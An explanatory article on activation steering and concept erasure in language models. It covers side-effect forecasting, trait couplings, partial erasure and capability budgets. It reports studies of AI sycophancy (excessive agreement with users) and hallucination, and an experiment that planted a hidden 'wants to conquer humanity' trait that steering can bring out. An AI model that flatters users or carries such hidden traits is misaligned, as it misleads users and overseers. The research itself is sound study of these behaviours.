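Exam scores don't show whether a model has become less cautious or more wordy. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how steering one behavior affects many others. It covered 67 behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. About 50 of these behaviors had a direction that reliably changed them as intended. The researchers steered along each of these directions at five strengths, avoiding those that produced degenerate text, and another model scored the responses from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

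Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, so steering one behavior typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Steering Gemma 3 4B towards taking initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent affected 9.

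One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. At one end, a model takes more initiative and explains more, and at the other it gives shorter, plainer answers. Many of the side effects may therefore come from the same change in style. But about half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed this pattern, and differences in response length explained at most 19% of them.

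Similarity between two steering directions predicted their side effects poorly. The cosine between directions explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the best of several alternative measures explained 23%. Similarity to a model's refusal direction didn't predict effects on refusal either, so a low cosine with a safety direction doesn't guarantee that steering is safe.

Symmetric similarity measures such as cosine can't fully predict side effects, because steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

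This can happen even in a completely linear model. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. Steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), and steering towards disclosure adds (0, 1). Later layers produce thoroughness in proportion to the first number minus the second, and disclosure in proportion to their sum.

| Steering | Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
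| Towards thoroughness | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Towards disclosure | (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

The two steering vectors are perpendicular (cosine 0), yet each affects the other behavior as strongly as its own. A vector's effect on a behavior depends on how closely it aligns with the combination of numbers that later layers use to produce that behavior, which can differ from the vector that steers it.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

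Ong and colleagues use this distinction to forecast side effects without steering the model. The forecast combines two things learned from ordinary, unsteered responses:

1. A linear probe for each behavior, written r, estimates from the hidden state how strongly a response shows that behavior.
2. A matrix W predicts the hidden state at the layer where the probes operate from the hidden state at the steered layer, four or five layers earlier.

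For a steering vector v, the predicted effect on a behavior is the dot product (Wv)·r, where r is the probe for that behavior. In the two-number example, W leaves v unchanged, the probe for thoroughness is (1, −1), and the probe for disclosure is (1, 1). The formula then gives the four changes in the table.

The method needed 1,288 to 2,039 responses per model, while measuring all the side effects directly took about 128,000. The researchers tested the method by withholding the measured effects for one behavior at a time and predicting them.

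Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behavior 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its predicted ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Two halves of the measured data correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91, so the predictions missed much of the pattern in the side effects.

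Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Even when the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the actual change in the hidden state, the rankings improved only modestly in some tests and not at all in others. The main evaluation covered only the 37 to 46 behaviors in each model that the probes could detect reliably.

The method was worse at predicting the size of an effect. Some behaviors change easily whichever behavior is steered, and ranking them by their average sensitivity identified the largest side effects better than the method did. But measuring these averages requires first steering the model towards many other behaviors. The scores also depend on the model that judged the responses. A second model gave very similar scores, but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of the fifteen behaviors tested.

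A forecast like this can help researchers decide which behaviors to test first, but it can't replace the tests, because between a fifth and a third of even the largest predicted effects went the opposite way from the prediction.

The accuracy figures are for steering and may not hold for ablation. To adapt the forecast to ablation, one could scale it for each token by the projection of that token's hidden state onto the deleted direction.

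### When removing the overlap doesn't remove the side effect

If two behaviors affect each other because their directions overlap, removing one behavior's direction from the other's steering vector should stop the side effect. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Behavioral Couplings* with pairs of behaviors they had deliberately linked by training Qwen3.5 9B on documents about fictitious characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships.

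The documents alone didn't make the model show either trait in the tests. But when the researchers steered it towards the first trait of a character, the second often appeared too:

| First trait | Second trait | Second trait's highest rate | After removing its direction from the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interested in quantum mechanics | Wants to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
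| Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages friendships | 70% | 60% |

Removing the second trait's direction from the steering vector did little to suppress that trait, which remained common. At its best setting, the vector still produced the first trait in 100% of responses. Without the documents, steering towards the first trait never produced the second.

The rates are rough estimates. Each is the highest the researchers found across many layers and strengths, and probably comes from only ten responses. The second trait also appeared only within limited ranges of layers and strengths, and the best settings shifted after the projection. But the effect appeared for all three characters, and chance is unlikely to explain it because the rate was zero without the documents.

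Hahm and colleagues conclude that linear overlap between the two extracted directions can't fully explain the coupling, but their result doesn't rule out every linear explanation. In the two-number example, the steering vectors are already perpendicular, so projecting one out of the other changes nothing and both side effects remain. Steering towards disclosure without affecting thoroughness requires removing the thoroughness *probe* direction, (1, −1), from the vector (0, 1). The resulting vector, (½, ½), raises disclosure by 1 and doesn't change thoroughness. Repeating the experiment with the second trait's probe direction, carried back to the steered layer, would test this explanation.

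A nonlinear explanation is also plausible. The model may have learned from the documents that the two traits belong to the same character, so steering towards one trait could lead later layers to produce the whole character's behavior, including the other trait. No projection of the steering vector would then reliably separate the traits, because the link arises after the edit.

Nearly independent directions can also have usefully similar effects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites a study that steered models towards personas marked by doubt or scrutiny. This reduced sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) 68% to 98% as much as steering with a sycophancy vector did, and it preserved accuracy when the user was right. The persona directions were largely independent of the sycophancy direction.

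The angle between two directions limits what a linear readout can recover after one is erased, but it doesn't determine how the frozen layers will process the edited state. Ablating one behavior's direction may therefore affect another behavior even when the cosine between their directions is small, so the second behavior still needs to be tested.

Hahm and colleagues removed the second trait from their own models only by training against it. They trained the model not to produce the second trait, then fine-tuned it to show the first. The same fine-tuning had previously brought out the second trait, but after this training it no longer appeared for any of the three characters. This approach requires knowing which behavior to train against, but the model had shown no sign of the second trait until something brought out the first.

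## Choosing how strongly to erase

Four settings control the strength of an erasure:

- *Fraction.* An eraser can remove all of the component along a direction or only part of it.
- *Dimensions.* It can delete one direction or several hundred. Full LEACE leaves no choice here, because it deletes exactly the directions that linear guardedness requires. With INLP, SAL and 2DAMA, someone has to choose the number of rounds, the number of directions or a threshold.
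- *Layers.* It can edit one layer, a band of layers or all of them.
- *Inputs.* It can edit every token or only some, as when Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. The skipped tokens keep the target concept.

### Removing part of a direction

Partial erasure of a binary concept moves each hidden state a fraction α of the way to where LEACE would put it, so setting α to 1 gives LEACE. In whitened space, this is the map I − αuuᵀ, where u is the unit vector in the target concept's direction.

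Suppose a second concept's direction has a cosine of 0.7 with u. The table shows how erasure affects least-squares readouts for the two concepts. It gives the share of the covariance between output and concept that survives for frozen readouts, and the share of explained variance that an unregularized linear readout can recover for refitted ones.

| α | Target, frozen | Second concept, frozen | Target, refitted | Second concept, refitted |
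|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 55.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 51% | 0% | 51% |

With frozen readouts, erasing at strength α removes a fraction α of the target's signal and 0.49α of the second concept's, so the ratio between the losses is the same at every strength. The ratio is also the same under squared error, where the losses in explained variance are α² and 0.49α². Lowering α therefore reduces the collateral damage only by leaving more of the target in place. Lowering the ratio requires changing the edit, for example by fitting it on better-balanced data or by protecting the second concept.

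Partial erasure can soften the behavior of a frozen model, but the refitted columns show why it can't hide a concept from anyone who can train a classifier. Any α below 1 shrinks the component along u without deleting it, and multiplying that component by 1/(1 − α) restores the original state. At α = 0.9, a new linear classifier only needs weights ten times as large in that direction to recover the target in full. A penalty on large weights would make this harder, but whoever trains the classifier chooses the penalty. Raising α above 1 doesn't help either, because the component then returns with its sign reversed.

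Strength also builds up across layers, so a weak setting repeated at many layers can amount to a strong erasure. If four successive layers each remove half of the same component, and nothing in between adds to it, only a sixteenth is left. That is equivalent to a single edit with α = 0.94, and the second concept keeps 54% of its signal.

### Measured trade-offs in gender erasure

Bordia and Bowman (2019) ran an early sweep of strengths in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*. They trained small recurrent networks with an added penalty on the part of the word embeddings that lies in the gender subspace. The weight of the penalty plays a similar role to α, although the method isn't a projection. They then generated text and measured how unevenly its words occurred near male and female words, with 0 meaning no bias.

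| Training text | Penalty with least bias | Bias with no penalty, the best penalty and a penalty of 1 | Perplexity at the same settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.01 | 0.74, 0.63, 0.84 | 62.6, 62.8, 62.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.01 | 0.70, 0.61, 0.74 | 67.7, 67.8, 69.6 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.5 | 0.51, 0.34, 0.62 | 118.0, 116.2, 120.6 |

In Bordia and Bowman's experiments, perplexity hardly changed at the best penalty, and on CNN/Daily Mail it fell. With stronger penalties, bias rose on all three datasets and perplexity rose on two. These results don't quite seem to fit their conclusion that reducing bias raises perplexity.

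The best penalty also depends on how one measures bias. The scores in the table are based on gendered words within ten words of each word. A second measure covers the whole text but gives distant words less weight. By that measure, the penalty reduced bias on WikiText-2, but every penalty tested on the other two datasets increased it.

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024) tested partial erasure more directly in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*. They compared a hard projection, which deletes the whole component along a gender direction, with a soft one, which deletes a fraction of it. They found the direction by analyzing the differences between the hidden states of paired sentences that differ only in gender. The fraction that the soft projection deletes is the share of the variation in those differences that the direction explains.

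These projections were applied to a BERT model already fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it did with 88.9% accuracy. The table shows accuracy with a hard or soft projection of the final sentence vector, as edits were added deeper in the network. The rows after the first are averages over several models.

| Places edited | Hard projection of final vector | Soft projection of final vector |
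|---|---|---|
| Final sentence vector only | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| Also layer 12, the last | 81.6% | 86.5% |
| Also layer 11 | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| Also attention in layer 11 | 71.9% | 79.1% |

Soft projection was more accurate in all 37 pairs of models that differed only in this setting. A four-point loss is large for deleting one direction. Some of that loss may come from shifting the average state, which soft projection does less.

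The best editing depth depended on the goal. Dawkins and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on pairs such as "The doctor prepared a pie" and "The woman prepared a pie", where the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. Their fairness score multiplies accuracy on these pairs by how often the answer stays the same when the gender changes. The best score rose from 0.04 without editing to 0.65 with edits down to layer 11, then fell to 0.41 when they added the attention edits. But stereotyping in BERT's original task of predicting the next sentence was lowest with the attention edits. Across 76 models, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.04, so a strength that works well on a general bias test may be a poor choice for a particular task.

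In 2DAMA, the strength of erasure depends mainly on the number of layers edited and on the threshold t, which sets how many dimensions to spare. Limisiewicz and colleagues varied both in Llama 2 13B. A higher threshold preserved more factual gender information but also more of the stereotype, and they chose 0.05 because their main aim was to reduce bias. Editing about a third of the layers worked best, starting two thirds of the way up and leaving out the top two layers.

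Their translation experiments show the benefits and drawbacks of a much higher threshold. WinoMT uses sentences built from templates, while BUG uses naturally occurring ones. The table gives the stereotype gap for both datasets, and a lower gap is better.

| Language | Measure | No edit | t = 0.05 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | WinoMT gap | 30.5 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| German | BUG gap | 7.8 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
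| German | Quality from English (chrF) | 58.1 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| Czech | WinoMT gap | 26.3 | 18.0 | 22.4 |
| Czech | BUG gap | 11.7 | 4.5 | 8.6 |
| Czech | Quality from English (chrF) | 53.8 | 49.9 | 50.4 |

Raising the threshold recovered less than a fifth of the lost translation quality. In Czech, it undid more than half of the reduction in stereotyping on both tests. In German, it didn't change the reduction on the templates but undid nearly all of it on natural sentences. Most of the lost quality therefore doesn't come from erasing the dimensions that the higher threshold spares. Editing fewer layers might recover more of it, but these results don't show whether it would.

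### Setting a budget for the damage

Someone who tries many strengths and keeps the best-looking one may have picked a lucky result. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reduces this risk by fixing the acceptable damage in advance. The method finds a *behavior–capability frontier*, the largest change in behavior available at each level of permitted damage. It was designed for steering, but the procedure carries over to erasure:

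1. Choose the layer using only data on the behavior.
2. Try a range of strengths at that layer, including zero. Measure the change in behavior and the change in accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.
3. Discard any strength that might exceed the budget. With a budget of 3 percentage points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy must be no worse than −3 on every benchmark.
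4. Keep the remaining strength with the largest change in behavior.
5. Test that setting on new data for both the behavior and the benchmarks, and don't choose again if it fails.

Using the worst benchmark instead of the average matters because the limiting benchmark differs between models. It was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the others.

Raj applied the procedure to seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Steering each behavior up and down in each model gave 56 cases per budget.

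| Budget | Cases with a nonzero strength | Passed both tests on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

Averaged over all nonzero settings, steering changed the probability of the intended answer almost as much on new data (12.4 percentage points) as on the selection data (12.5). The failures at the 1-point budget came almost entirely from the benchmarks. Of the 24 settings, 23 still changed the behavior, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

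Some of these failures may be statistical noise. With 1,500 questions, an edit that changes 5% of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse, doesn't affect true accuracy. But the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would reach about 1 point below zero, so the edit could easily fail a 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges this problem. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions, so a 1-point budget is only practical with a large test set.

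The budget also protects only what the benchmarks measure. At the 3-point budget, on average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average fall is still well over 3 points. The stronger the steering was relative to the typical size of the hidden states, the more text prediction worsened (a rank correlation of 0.82).

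Behavior measured on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to free writing. Steering raised or lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering hallucination in either direction raised the hallucination score by about the same amount. The budget for an erasure should therefore include the protected concept, and the tests should resemble how people will use the model.

### Nonlinear erasure at the strong end

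Full linear erasure still leaves information about the concept that a nonlinear classifier can find. Removing that too does more damage to other information. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small networks that gradually transform the vectors. Each network reduces the vectors' statistical dependence on the target concept, using a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, while trying to preserve other information.

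*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a similar measure but preserves information differently. One network produces the erased vector, and a second has to rebuild the original from that vector and the target's label. Because the second network receives the label separately, the erased vector only needs to carry the rest of the original's information.

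Simai and colleagues compared how accurately professions could be predicted from biographies after each method had erased gender. The table gives approximate accuracies. The ranges for Obliviator cover versions trained with and without profession labels, while the newer method never uses these labels.

| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, newer method |
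|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

For BERT, a gender accuracy of 56% is about chance. LEACE left profession accuracy at 77% to 78% in the earlier experiments on BERT vectors. Those experiments used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that, compared with linear erasure, the newer method lowers profession accuracy by a few more points and Obliviator lowers it by about twenty more.

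Profession labels help Obliviator by identifying the information it should keep. Without them, it preserves information according to how prominent it is in the original vectors, so it can lose a weak signal that matters for the task while keeping stronger ones that don't. The labels help most near the end of the erasure, when the remaining gender information is most entangled with the task. Akbari and colleagues found that with labels, erasing gender from DeepSeek's vectors only slightly reduced profession accuracy. They infer that the size of the loss depends partly on how a particular model has organized the information. The loss also grew when they skewed the data to make the erasure target and the task more strongly correlated.

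As with linear erasure, some loss is unavoidable when profession is correlated with gender. The theory behind the newer method assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept being erased. That isn't true of these biographies, although small departures from the assumption did little harm in a simulation.

Both methods also output vectors in a new form that the later layers of a frozen language model can't use, so they are best suited to vectors that will go to a newly trained classifier. The second network in Simai and colleagues' method can convert vectors back to the original form, but they warn that its errors can accumulate when a model generates text this way.

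### A worked decision

Suppose a team wants to erase stereotypical gender from a 32-layer language model while protecting factual gender, and it measures six settings. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Setting | Stereotype effect left in output | Layers where a linear classifier finds the target | Factual gender lost | Rise in text-prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE at half strength, last layer | 50% | 32 | 5% | 0.1% |
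| LEACE, last layer | 12% | 31 | 10% | 0.2% |
| SAL, last layer | 12% | 31 | 30% | 0.5% |
| SPLINCE, last layer | 12% | 31 | 3% | 0.4% |
| LEACE, every layer | 4% | 0 | 35% | 6% |
| SAL, every layer | 4% | 0 | 60% | 15% |

The team can first discard any setting that is *dominated*, meaning that another is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. LEACE dominates SAL at the last layer and across all layers. Half-strength LEACE remains only because it raises text-prediction loss by 0.3 points less than SPLINCE does. If the margin of error is at least 0.3 points, the team should test on more text before treating the difference as real.

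If the goal is fairness, the team should write down its requirements before looking at the table. If it will accept at most 20% of the stereotype effect remaining, a 5% loss of factual gender and a 1% rise in text-prediction loss, only SPLINCE at the last layer qualifies. Without the limit on factual gender, ordinary LEACE would be the better choice, since it removes as much of the stereotype and does less general damage.

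The team should then test SPLINCE on new prompts. If SPLINCE fails, the team needs another set of new prompts to test a different setting, because the results on the first set influenced the choice of that setting.

An interpretability experiment that tests how much the model relies on stereotypical gender when it predicts text needs a different setting. Editing only the last layer is too late, because earlier layers may already have used the gender information. LEACE at every layer is the only remaining setting that blocks linear access throughout the model. Its 6% rise in loss would rule it out for the fairness goal, but here that rise is what the researchers want to measure.

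The removal of factual gender is a bigger problem for this experiment, because it may account for part of the 6%. The researchers could estimate that part by erasing factual gender alone. If erasing all of it raised the loss by 2%, and the damage were roughly proportional to the amount erased, erasing 35% would explain about 0.7 of the 6 points. They would also need the controls described earlier, for which they could use the discarded SAL setting.
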